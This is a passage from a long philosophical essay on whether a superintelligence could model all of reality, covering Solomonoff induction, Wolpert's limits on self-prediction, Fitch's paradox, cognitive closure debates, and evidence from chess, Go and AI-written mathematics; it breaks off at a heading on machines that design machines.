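If the shortest program for the true process has 1,000 bits, the squared differences between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most about 347 on average, however long the process runs. A forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so the learner makes at most 34,700 such forecasts on average. If the process involves no chance, the learner guesses wrong at most 1,000 times, because each wrong guess rules out hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight.

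Someone who knew the process in advance would have a total of zero, so no mind could improve on the ideal learner by more than 347. But an ordinary forecaster may have far more room to improve. If she takes the binary digits of pi for coin tosses, her *d* is 1/2 every time, which adds 1/4 to her total with each digit. The ideal learner would soon predict almost every digit, so the gap between their totals would grow without limit.

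Even a perfect thinker cannot avoid some errors. Suppose a device prints 1,000 bits chosen by coin toss, then repeats them forever. Any mind that sees only the output will guess about 500 of the first 1,000 wrong. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar example in which a learner sees one complicated image again and again. Before the first showing, the limit on its errors is around a million. Seeing the image once, which no amount of reasoning could replace, lowers that limit to almost nothing.

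Nobody can build the ideal learner, because no program can compute its forecasts exactly. Those forecasts depend on which programs would print the record so far. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A real machine could run many programs side by side and add each program's weight to a total once it has printed the record. The total would rise towards the correct value, but the machine could not compute how close it was.

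Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated what falling short of the ideal can cost. They measure the shortfall by *η*, the number of bits by which a learner's forecasts are worse than the ideal learner's, averaged over all possible worlds with more weight on simple ones. The average extra error is only about as large as *η*. In the worst case, however, the total error is of the order of

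*K*(*μ*) + *η* · 2^*K*(*μ*).

For a process of 30 bits and an *η* of just 0.01, the second term is about 10.7 million. It can be this large because a learner may have no skill in situations it was very unlikely to meet. Suppose the ideal learner gives some opening sequence a one-in-a-billion chance. Another learner could match it everywhere else but treat the next ten million outputs after that sequence as coin tosses. On average, it would do only about 0.01 bits worse, but if the world did begin with that sequence, it would make ten million useless forecasts in a row. Li and Teng think such results help explain why language models do well on most benchmarks and badly in rare situations.

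### What the evidence leaves open

Solomonoff's limit applies to predictions. If two programs print the same outputs forever, the learner doesn't need to find out which is correct, and couldn't find out however long it watched. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

Cause and effect are a common example. Suppose a survey of a town finds the following.

| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
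|---|---|---|
| Drinks coffee in the evening | 40% | 10% |
| Drinks none | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps coffee ruins sleep. Half the town drinks it, and it raises the chance of a bad night from 20% to 80%. Or perhaps bad sleep makes people drink coffee. Half the town sleeps badly, and tiredness raises the chance of evening coffee from 20% to 80%. Both accounts produce exactly this table, and surveying a million more people would not separate them. The same is true of any such table, because

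*P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*).

The accounts differ about what would happen if somebody intervened. If the town's shops stopped selling coffee, bad sleep would fall from 50% to 20% on the first account and stay at 50% on the other. A mind that had only the survey could therefore predict how a stranger sleeps from whether she drinks coffee and still not understand why. A more intelligent mind would have more ways to decide between the accounts, but they all add evidence that isn't in the survey. It might notice whether the coffee or the bad sleep came first, see how people slept after a shop happened to close, or know enough biology to judge one account much more likely.

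Intervention doesn't always help either. If Bohmian mechanics and its rivals give the same odds for every experiment, no experiment can distinguish them. A mind could still prefer the simplest theory, as Solomonoff's learner does, but if two theories need programs of nearly equal length, changing the programming language could change which one is simpler. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, but it isn't further evidence for either.

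### Three pictures of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) suggests that very intelligent minds would need surprisingly little evidence. In it, a human world with an average IQ of 140 receives a series of coded pictures, years apart, from outside its universe. Its people have so much time and talent for each picture that they soon work out a great deal about the physics outside. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

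The amount of data is no obstacle to this. A picture with a million pixels can easily carry a million bits, and the basic laws of physics would probably fit in far fewer. The history of physics also supports Yudkowsky's view that people are slow to use what they have. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. The mathematics of curved space already existed, but Einstein did not explain the difference until 1915, 56 years later, and a better mind might have done so much sooner.

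But most of the bits in a picture have nothing to do with gravity. Three frames show the apple at three heights, which is enough to calculate one acceleration, in pixels per frame squared. They can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights. They also can't show that a heavier apple would fall the same way, or how many metres a pixel covers. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than a millionth of a millimetre, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same three pictures, and the superintelligence could choose between them only by simplicity or other evidence.

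The story makes a good case that a stronger mind would think of the right theory much earlier and would know which observation to make next. But it does not show that a few pictures could establish the theory. By the end, Yudkowsky's humans are also acting on the outside world, so they can test their ideas in a way that no series of pictures would allow.

### A model smaller than the world

Even a knower with unlimited access to evidence needs somewhere to store it. For example, a world of ten switches has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, but if four of those switches serve as a mind's memory, the memory has only 16. It can record the positions of four of the other six switches, or it can record how many of the six are on, which has seven possible answers and so needs only three switches. The memory can therefore describe part of the outside world in full detail or all of it coarsely, but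 not all of it in full detail.

It takes 1.5 × 10²³ numbers to describe the molecules in a litre of air, and about 10 bits to record each number to one part in a thousand. A memory that stored one bit in every carbon atom would therefore need 30 grams of carbon to describe 1.2 grams of air. At that rate, a memory holding a full description of the world would weigh about 25 times as much as the world.

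A short description could cover the whole world if the world followed a simple enough pattern, such as every second switch being on. The laws of physics may well be that simple. But there might be no way to describe the positions of particular molecules that is much shorter than listing them. A knower inside the world could never hold the full list in memory at once, even if it had a short program that would print it.

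This limit rules out a complete model of the world at the finest grain, but still allows a complete understanding of any one thing. The knower can store exact laws, study any small object closely and describe everything else coarsely. When a coarse level is closed, as with the number of molecules in each chamber of the Ehrenfest model, finer detail would not improve predictions of that level's future. A larger memory would let the knower study more of the world in detail, but the added memory would also be part of the world to be described.

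### Asking a device about its own answer

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that even a mind with unlimited memory, like Laplace's demon, could not be right about everything if it were part of the world it described. He defines a device by how somebody sets it up and whether it then concludes "yes" or "no". The device can find out a fact if, for each value the fact might have, some setup guarantees that it will correctly answer whether the fact has that value.

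A device that can answer only "yes" or "no" cannot correctly answer the question of whether it will answer "no". If it says "yes", it is wrong because it did not answer "no", and if it says "no", it is wrong because it did answer "no".

The question can also concern something outside the device. Suppose the device must predict whether a lamp will light at noon, and an engineer has connected the lamp so that it will light if the device has answered "no" and stay dark if it has answered "yes". Nobody can set up the device to answer correctly. Wolpert points out that this doesn't depend on chaos, quantum theory or a lack of computing power. The result holds in a finite, deterministic world, even if the engineer programs the correct answer into the device beforehand.

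Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers whether a team of demons could do better than one. A second device could watch the first and correctly predict the lamp. But the team as a whole is also a device, and an engineer could connect another lamp to the team's final answer.

Two devices also can't always predict each other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. The theorem requires the two to be independent, meaning that however one is set up, the other can still be set up in any way. In a group of such devices, at most one can predict all the others.

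These results refute the claim that a mind inside the world could guarantee a right answer to every question, but they show little about how much it would fail to know. Wolpert says that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular questions, not every question that someone could construct. He also says that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the effects of her own forecast. Suppose that if she announces a crowd of *x* at the beach, 10,000 − *x*/2 people will come. If she announces 6,667, about that many will come. The lamp is different because neither possible answer would be true once given.

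The limit also applies to prediction, not to explanation. The device could contain a full diagram of the lamp's wiring and explain why the lamp would light after a "no" and why neither answer could be right.

### Understanding a program that simulates its user

A related theorem concerns whether a mind could fully understand itself. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, adopts a strict standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people do not really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. By this standard, understanding a person's thinking would require having a program that gave the same answers as that person and understanding how the program behaves.

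Charlesworth's theorem states that either no program can reproduce all of a person's answers, or there is a particular question about whether a program will ever stop that the person can't answer correctly. Suppose a program *P* does give the same answers as a woman called Ada. The argument, which goes back to Turing, then works as follows:

1. A programmer writes a new program, *Q*, which uses *P* to find out how Ada would answer the question "Will *Q* ever stop?"
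2. If Ada would say that *Q* stops, *Q* runs forever.
3. If Ada would say that *Q* never stops, *Q* stops.
4. If Ada would never answer, *Q* waits forever.

Whatever Ada does, she fails to give the right answer. Her friend Ben may be able to give it, but there is a similar question that he can't answer. The theorem also applies to a team of people working with their computers, and to a superintelligence. More intelligence changes which question a mind can't answer, but there will always be such a question as long as a program could reproduce the mind's answers.

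In 1951 the logician Kurt Gödel proposed a similar pair of alternatives for the human mind. His argument assumed that human mathematical reasoning never produces a contradiction, though real people's reasoning plainly does. Charlesworth's theorem doesn't need that assumption. Ada can make any number of mistakes, although only her first answer to each question counts.

Charlesworth concludes that no mind can fully comprehend itself, but this depends heavily on how strictly one defines "fully". Ada might understand every part of *P*, explain all her habits and know exactly why she fails on *Q*, and she would still fail his test because of one wrong answer. The other alternative, that her brain uses true randomness, is also less damaging than it looks. No program could then reproduce her exact answers, but one with access to a random source might reproduce their probabilities, and that would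 seem to be all there is to understand about the random part. In practice, a simulation of Ada would probably be so long that she could never finish reading *Q*, and this would limit her understanding of herself much more than the theorem does.

### Fitch's paradox

A short proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963 applies to every possible knower, not just computers and other physical devices. Suppose Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs on his head when he died, and nobody ever knows this. Call the fact about his hair *p*.

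1. It is true that *p*, and it is true that nobody ever knows *p*.
2. So "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" is also true.
3. If anyone knew that combined statement, she would know both halves, and so would know *p*.
4. But people can know only what is true, so the other half would have to be true as well, and nobody would ever know *p*. This contradicts step 3.
5. Therefore nobody can know the combined statement, even though it is true.

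It follows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time. Philosophers call this result a paradox because it seems absurd. Fitch learned of the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom historians later identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

The simplest reply is to accept that some truths are unknowable. Timothy Williamson does, and he thinks the proof is surprising but not paradoxical. The proof is a serious problem only for philosophers who hold that every truth could in principle be known.

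Some of those philosophers narrow their claim. Neil Tennant proposed that every truth is knowable unless knowing it would involve a contradiction. This avoids the paradox, but critics complain that it simply excludes the cases that cause trouble. Michael Dummett suggested limiting the claim to basic statements, such as the one about Caesar's hair, and not applying it to all the more complex statements built from them.

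Others change the logic. Intuitionistic logic does not let people infer a statement merely from the falsity of its denial. In this logic, Fitch's argument shows that there is no truth that nobody ever knows, but it doesn't follow that each truth is known by somebody. Many people find this hard to accept, because it still rules out the claim that there is a truth about Caesar's hair that nobody will ever know.

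Dorothy Edgington argued that someone in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. If a servant had counted Caesar's hairs, he might have known that in the actual world the number was odd and nobody knew it. But it is hard to explain how a servant who exists only in that other situation could think about our world rather than one of the countless others that differ from it slightly.

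The proof seems sound, and its conclusion that some truths are unknowable is a problem mainly for people who already believe that truth depends on what people can find out. The proof also doesn't rule out discovering the fact about Caesar's hair itself. If a superintelligence somehow worked out the number, the statement "*p*, and nobody ever knows *p*" would always have been false, so it would not be a truth that the superintelligence had missed.

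## Whether some truths are beyond human minds but not beyond all minds

Fitch's unknowable truths are beyond every mind, whereas cognitive closure would put some truths beyond people but perhaps not beyond other kinds of mind. Much of the debate about cognitive closure concerns one example, consciousness.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a kind of mind closed to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead to a grasp of that property. The property can still be real. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could watch a puddle dry up and wonder where the water went, but it could never explain the drying in terms of molecules, because it has never seen one. The physical world would always be mysterious to it, although nothing in that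 world would be strange in itself.

McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness, such as the feeling of pain. His argument has five steps:

1. Brains produce consciousness, and since this is not a miracle, some natural property of the brain must explain it. Call this property *P*.
2. People cannot find *P* by introspection, which means attending to their own experience. Someone with toothache notices the pain but not how the pain depends on her brain.
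3. They cannot find *P* by perception. The senses show things laid out in space, and no spatial feature of the brain seems able to explain why there is a pain.
4. They cannot infer *P* from what they perceive. Scientists introduce unseen things to explain what they see, often by extending it, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. But physical observations of the brain need only physical explanations, so they would never lead anyone to *P*.
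5. People form their concepts of the brain and of consciousness only in these ways, so they cannot form the concept of *P*.

McGinn's second argument concerns bats, which find their way by echoes. He thinks people cannot conceive of what this is like for the bat. A general theory of consciousness would explain how the bat's brain produces that experience, and nobody could understand the theory without understanding the experience. So people could not grasp a general theory even if they found a theory that explained human consciousness.

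In a footnote, McGinn concludes that bigger brains would not help our descendants solve the problem if they still formed these concepts from perception and introspection. A very different mind might find it easy, perhaps one that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses. But he leaves open whether any possible mind, however intelligent, could solve it, and says he would not be surprised if none could.

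The fourth step seems the weakest. It assumes that scientists reason from observations of the brain alone, but they can also use what people report. If a patient says that a flash disappeared just when some activity in her brain stopped, a scientist can look for whatever connects the two. Similarly, people needed the idea that the moon pulls on the water to explain why the tides follow the moon. Someone who studied only the moon would have had no reason to think of it. McGinn could reply that no concept found in this way would make the link between brain and experience intelligible. But that reply would rely on the third step, and on the feeling that nothing anyone could discover in the brain would help.

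### Mysteries for rats and for people

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, thinks it is a truism that there are limits to what human minds can understand. In earlier work he separated problems, which people can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot. On this view, what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Rats, for example, never learn to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, such as one where the right turns come at the second, third, fifth and seventh junctions. More training doesn't help, because they lack the concept. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and Chomsky expects that whatever makes some thoughts possible likewise rules out others.

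The comparison with bodies makes it likely that human minds have a definite structure, but not that the structure puts any truth out of reach. Chomsky also mentions that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees, but a species can understand an ability it lacks. Biologists have worked out a good deal of how these insects find their way home, and Chomsky grants that people can sometimes match them with instruments.

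Chomsky also makes a historical argument. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries held that people understand something only if a skilled craftsman could in principle build it, as a machine whose parts push one another. But in Newton's theory, gravity acts between bodies that don't touch. Newton called this an absurdity and spent the rest of his life looking for a way around it. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their aim from understanding the world to having theories they could understand.

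If so, scientists reached a limit to human understanding three centuries ago and carried on anyway. But that limit has since moved. In Einstein's theory, matter curves the space and time around it, and changes in the curvature spread no faster than light, so gravity no longer acts instantly at a distance. The theory did not restore the view of the world as a machine, but it removed the feature of gravity that Newton had found absurd.

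The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) gave the name epistemic boundedness to the idea that the mind's structure constrains which problems people can solve and so what they can know. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis explain in *The end of science?* (2020) that Fodor thought this had to be true of every mind, because any finite thinking system has a structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. He dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. If he was right, a superintelligence would also have gaps in what it could know, but they might be different from ours or much smaller, because his argument doesn't establish where any particular mind's limits lie.

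In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his 1991 review of McGinn's book for the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that, on McGinn's view, people are either not smart enough to explain consciousness or smart in the wrong way. He left open whether this was true, but took no comfort in the thought that somebody else might be able to explain consciousness. He argued that our only real notion of explanation is explanation for us, and asked how a thing with no explanation would differ from one that only God could explain.

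Beings that understood something humans did not might be able to show it by using their explanation. Suppose some material baffled every physicist, but visitors from another planet could predict how it would behave under any new conditions. Their success would be good evidence that they understood something we did not. Consciousness is a harder case, because if the visitors claimed to have built a machine that feels pain, nobody could check by looking at it.

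### Questions without answers

Writers who defend closure often point out that monkeys cannot understand electrons. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, replies that a monkey cannot understand the question either, and isn't even baffled by it. People understand the question of how brains produce consciousness, so they are not in the monkey's position. Dennett argues that to make a convincing case, McGinn needs a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

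McGinn's mind that wonders about the puddle is imaginary. He also mentions children, who may recognise a problem they can't solve, but they may become able to solve it as they grow up. Adults can be in a similar position. Greek geometers asked how to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a ruler and compass. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel used algebra that the Greeks did not have to prove that this cannot be done for every angle. For more than 2,000 years, people had understood the question but lacked the concepts needed to answer it. This supports McGinn's claim that a mind can understand a question without being able to answer it. It does not support closure, because humans eventually developed the missing concepts.

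Dennett also objects that Chomsky and Fodor have both praised the human ability to deal with infinitely many sentences. If people can understand all of these, he asks, why not the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness? This argument is less convincing, because someone can follow the grammar of a sentence without having the concepts it uses. Most people can see how the words fit together in "every compact manifold has a finite atlas" without knowing what it means.

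Dennett's point about the monkey also raises the worry that people would never notice their own gaps, if a mind that is closed to an answer is usually closed to the question as well. David Wolpert, who proved the theorem about the device and the lamp, explores this in his essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022). A single-celled paramecium cannot wonder about what it cannot conceive of, and Wolpert asks whether people are in the same position with respect to parts of reality. He thinks human language is far more limited than people usually suppose, and he asks whether mathematics shares its limits, since people write mathematics as finite strings of symbols.

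Nobody can count the questions that people are unable to ask, but people, unlike a paramecium, can ask why something happens without having any idea what the answer would look like. For example, astronomers have noticed that the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can explain, and they can ask why without yet knowing the cause. Anything unimaginable that affected what people observe would probably raise a question of this kind. Wolpert's worry is stronger for truths that make no difference to anything people observe.

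### Theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing representational closure, the inability ever to produce a true theory of something, with psychological closure, the inability ever to grasp a theory intuitively. Astronomers before Copernicus intuitively grasped the theory that the earth was at the centre of the universe, but it was false. Quantum theory predicts experiments extremely well, but many physicists say it makes no intuitive sense.

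Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A square that moves at right angles to itself sweeps out a cube, and a cube that moved in a fourth direction would sweep out a tesseract. The cube's 8 corners appear once at the start of the movement and once at the end, so the tesseract has 16 corners. It has 12 edges from the start, 12 from the end and 8 traced by the moving corners, for a total of 32. The same reasoning gives 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 square faces. Mathematicians can describe the shape exactly, though they can't picture it as they picture a cube.

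The accusation seems fair to part of McGinn's argument. In the third step, he invites readers to imagine a visible feature of the brain that would remove their bafflement, and predicts they will fail. They might fail even with the true theory in front of them. But his fourth step is about how people acquire concepts, and Vlerick and Boudry's distinction weakens it less. They say they have shown only that McGinn's argument does not work, not that every truth is open to the human mind.

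A person can also understand a theory to some extent without finding it intuitive. Understanding why something is so includes knowing how it would differ under other conditions. The rule that a cube's corners double with each added dimension provides this knowledge without a picture, by showing, for example, that a five-dimensional cube would have 32 corners. But if only a computer could apply a theory, people would have its correct predictions without grasping the reasons for them, just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing what causes the tides.

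Intuition can improve with practice, too. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert often knows roughly what to expect before calculating, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. Physicists also build new comparisons on older ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons as planets. The idea that planets circle the sun had itself once seemed strange, and Newton made it easier to grasp by imagining a cannonball fired sideways from a mountaintop. Students still learn Rutherford's picture, then find out where it fails and move on to a better one.

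### Tools and other people

Dennett points out that an unaided human brain probably cannot grasp long division, let alone calculus. People manage both with pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to ask what a single, isolated brain can understand. People build instruments that turn ultraviolet light, which nobody can see, into something visible, and they use computers to model the climate, which no scientist could do in her head. Physicists as a community understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist does.

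It is less clear that a community can always understand something none of its members understands. One physicist might know how a collider's magnets work while another knows how to pick out the rare collisions that matter. Together they can say what would have happened if a magnet had failed, because each can explain the relevant part to the other. But in some explanations, a thousand facts might matter only because of how they all fit together. If nobody could take in more than a few at a time, the community might know every fact without anyone understanding why the result followed.

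To show how unreliable predictions about the limits of human understanding can be, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never understand curved space or quantum physics, because their brains had evolved among slow objects in weak gravity. Human biology has changed little since then, but people have developed theories of both.

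Boudry and colleagues expect that if human knowledge has a limit, people will approach it gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last and no point at which progress becomes impossible. They also argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery has to show that no possible combination of tools would bring people closer to solving it. That is a reasonable demand of McGinn, who claims to know that people will never explain consciousness. But nobody has shown that some combination of tools would let people reach every truth either, and Boudry and colleagues admit that some theories may never be fully understood.

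### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends a much stronger claim. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be explained. The idea draws on the theory of computation. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The argument goes roughly like this:

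1. Every thinking being is a physical system, and a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
2. So whatever goes on in an alien or a superintelligence when it understands something, a universal computer could reproduce it with the right program.
3. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, so people can perform any computation too.
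4. The only differences left between one explainer and another are speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers.

If this is right, people can understand any truth that some other mind can. A superintelligence might find an explanation first, but people could always come to understand it.

The argument weakens the comparison with animals. Most adults can follow an arbitrary list of instructions, but a dog cannot, however much paper it has. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people like universal computers. If so, a dog's inability to understand some things is poor evidence that there are things people cannot understand.

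A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose one thought in a superintelligence takes 10¹⁵ simple steps. A person who did one step per second would need about 32 million years, and even if she lived that long, she might finish with no idea what the thought was about. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a book of rules. He could answer perfectly without understanding anything he wrote.

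Some of Searle's critics reply that the man is part of a larger system, and that the system understands Chinese. They may be right, but this does not help Deutsch, because if the person with the pencil is running another mind, that mind has the explanation and she doesn't. A faster computer would shorten the 32 million years but would not give her the explanation.

Deutsch thinks understanding comes from a creative process in which people guess explanations and criticise them. He does not claim that every universal computer understands what it computes, since a laptop is universal but explains nothing. Universal computation is therefore not enough to support his conclusion that no explanation is beyond human minds. He also needs human guesswork to be able to reach every explanation, and nobody has proved a theorem about this comparable to Turing's theorem about computers.

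Deutsch relies partly on an analogy with numerals. The Romans needed new symbols for larger and larger numbers, while ten digits are enough to write any whole number if each digit's value depends on its position. Deutsch thinks human explanation made a similar jump to universality. That is possible, but mathematicians can say exactly which numbers a system of numerals has to cover, and no one can do the same for explanations. Chomsky, who discusses Deutsch's claim that progress is unbounded, objects that a search can go on forever and still leave things out, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek.

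Differences among people also count against the claim that only speed and memory matter. Some students work at mathematics for years and never follow proofs that others grasp in an hour. If the claim were true, a slow student with enough time and paper could learn whatever a quick one can. Deutsch attributes such differences to people's ideas and interests, not the capacity of their brains. He must sometimes be right, because a student who hates the subject or had a bad teacher can look incapable.

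Deutsch's account works less well for people with severe intellectual disabilities, some of whom never learn to count despite years of teaching. Their brains resemble other human brains far more than a dog's brain does, so a brain can be almost typical of our species and still not be a universal explainer. Deutsch could say that these people lack the crucial process and that anyone who has it can understand everything, but he would then need a way to tell who has it without looking at what they understand.

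Paper is also a poor substitute for working memory. To see why a proof works, a reader has to keep several facts in mind together and see how they are related. She may not be able to take in 50 facts at once, even if they are all on one page. People usually get around this by finding a concept that combines many facts, such as "prime number". Deutsch's conclusion survives if such a concept always exists and people can always learn it, but defenders of closure deny this.

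Charlesworth's theorem shows that some truths are beyond one mind but not another. Ada cannot correctly say whether the program *Q* will stop, but her friend Ben can. She is still not closed to the answer in McGinn's sense, because once she has given a wrong answer, Ben can explain the trick to her, and she will understand it as well as he does.

### What players have learned from machines

Machines that outperform people offer a way to test these ideas, because they may have discovered things that no human knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to pass on what the chess program AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. PNAS published a version of the work in 2025.

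The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that appeared when it chose one line of play over a worse one, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another program could learn it from example positions and it seemed to go beyond what human games contain. Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on new positions that involved the same concepts.

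This is direct evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman player that they did not already know. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond existing human knowledge and still be within human grasp. But the study had only four players, and if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. They may also have improved just because they had warmed up, which could be tested with a second group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. A player can also learn to recognise where a move works without learning why.

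The researchers' choice of concepts matters even more for the question of closure. They dropped any concept that another program could not learn, so the hardest ones may never have reached the grandmasters. Good results from the grandmasters therefore cannot show that no concept is beyond human minds.

The evidence from Go covers many more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these moves tended to be good.

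These were real games, but comparing play before and after AlphaGo cannot rule out other causes of the improvement. Professionals can also memorise a program's openings without knowing the reasons for them. And because a program rated the moves, the results show that human moves came closer to those that programs rate highly, which probably, but not certainly, means that the humans played better.

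Professionals still lose to the best programs in ordinary games. This may be because the programs calculate much further ahead, not because people are unable to form some concept. The programs have blind spots too. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won almost all his games against a superhuman Go program by slowly surrounding one of its groups of stones, a danger that human players would normally notice. Another program had discovered the weakness, but Pelrine understood the method well enough to use it without help. The episode fits Fodor's view that every mind has limits, even one far better than people at the task it was built for.

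### Mathematics that computers can check

Mathematics is a harder test than games because mathematicians want to know why a result is true as well as whether it is. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open question in computer science.

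A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A proof that passes this check is very unlikely to contain mistakes in reasoning, but mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the result is new.

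Early reports disagree about what people outside OpenAI had confirmed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed the findings and that mathematicians had yet to confirm the most important claims. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland separately questioned the claim that a single AI agent solved such problems in one attempt. He said people should treat it as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

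Even a confirmed proof may not show mathematicians why a result is true. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. You can prove this by noting that it is true for *n* = 1, and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Anyone can check those two steps, but a picture makes the reason clearer. To enlarge a square of *n* by *n* dots, you add *n* dots along one side, *n* along another and one in the corner, which makes 2*n* + 1, the next odd number. Someone who sees this can also work out how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube.

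The manuscripts may or may not contain insights of this kind. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether the proofs are clear enough for others to follow and build on. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups of results and plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. The early evidence almost entirely concerned whether the proofs were correct, and it was far too soon to tell how well people could understand them.

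It may take a long time to find out whether a truth is beyond human minds. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Fifty years later, mathematicians are confident that the theorem is true but still have no proof short enough to check comfortably by hand. The lack of such a proof does not show that the reason is beyond human minds, because there may be no simpler reason for any mind to find. The same may be true of the longest wins in chess endgame tables.

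A short proof that depended on a new concept would be better evidence of closure if machines could use the concept to solve many problems but mathematicians could not use it at all, even after years of study. Neither AlphaZero's concepts nor the 2026 manuscripts have yet provided such a case. One is still possible despite the grandmasters' success, because people who can learn many of a machine's concepts may still be unable to learn the next.

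## What the limits imply for superintelligence

People who say a superintelligence would model all of reality might mean that it would know every fact, that it would explain more deeply everything humans already explain, or just that it would far outperform humans. The limits on understanding and prediction affect these three claims differently, so a good argument against one may not count against the others.

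No mind inside the world could know every fact. Its memory would be smaller than the world, and an engineer could always connect a lamp whose behaviour the mind could not correctly announce. A superintelligence could more plausibly find out any single fact it chose to look into, since limited memory would not prevent that. But it would still need evidence. If nobody counted the hairs on Caesar's head and every trace of them is gone, it would have nothing to reason from. As far as anyone knows, it also couldn't predict which way an electron will go in a magnet when the odds of up and down are even.

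The claim about deeper explanations holds for some questions but not others. If Strevens is right about Boyle's law, nobody can improve on the physicist's explanation of it. Many other explanations are incomplete only because people have not found out more. A surgeon can say that her patient felt nothing because of the general anaesthetic, but nobody fully understands how anaesthetics take away consciousness. Anyone who worked that out would understand the patient's case better. A superintelligence might also explain things that people have not explained at all, and if Deutsch is wrong, people might be unable to follow some of those explanations.

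A ceiling on performance counts against the claim about outperforming people only where people are already close to the ceiling. At noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can beat a careful player. Perfect play is a ceiling in chess too, but the best humans are far enough below it that programs now play much better than they do. A machine can also outperform people without having a deeper explanation. An endgame table plays the endings it covers better than any grandmaster, but it contains no reasons for its moves.

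### A machine that designs better machines

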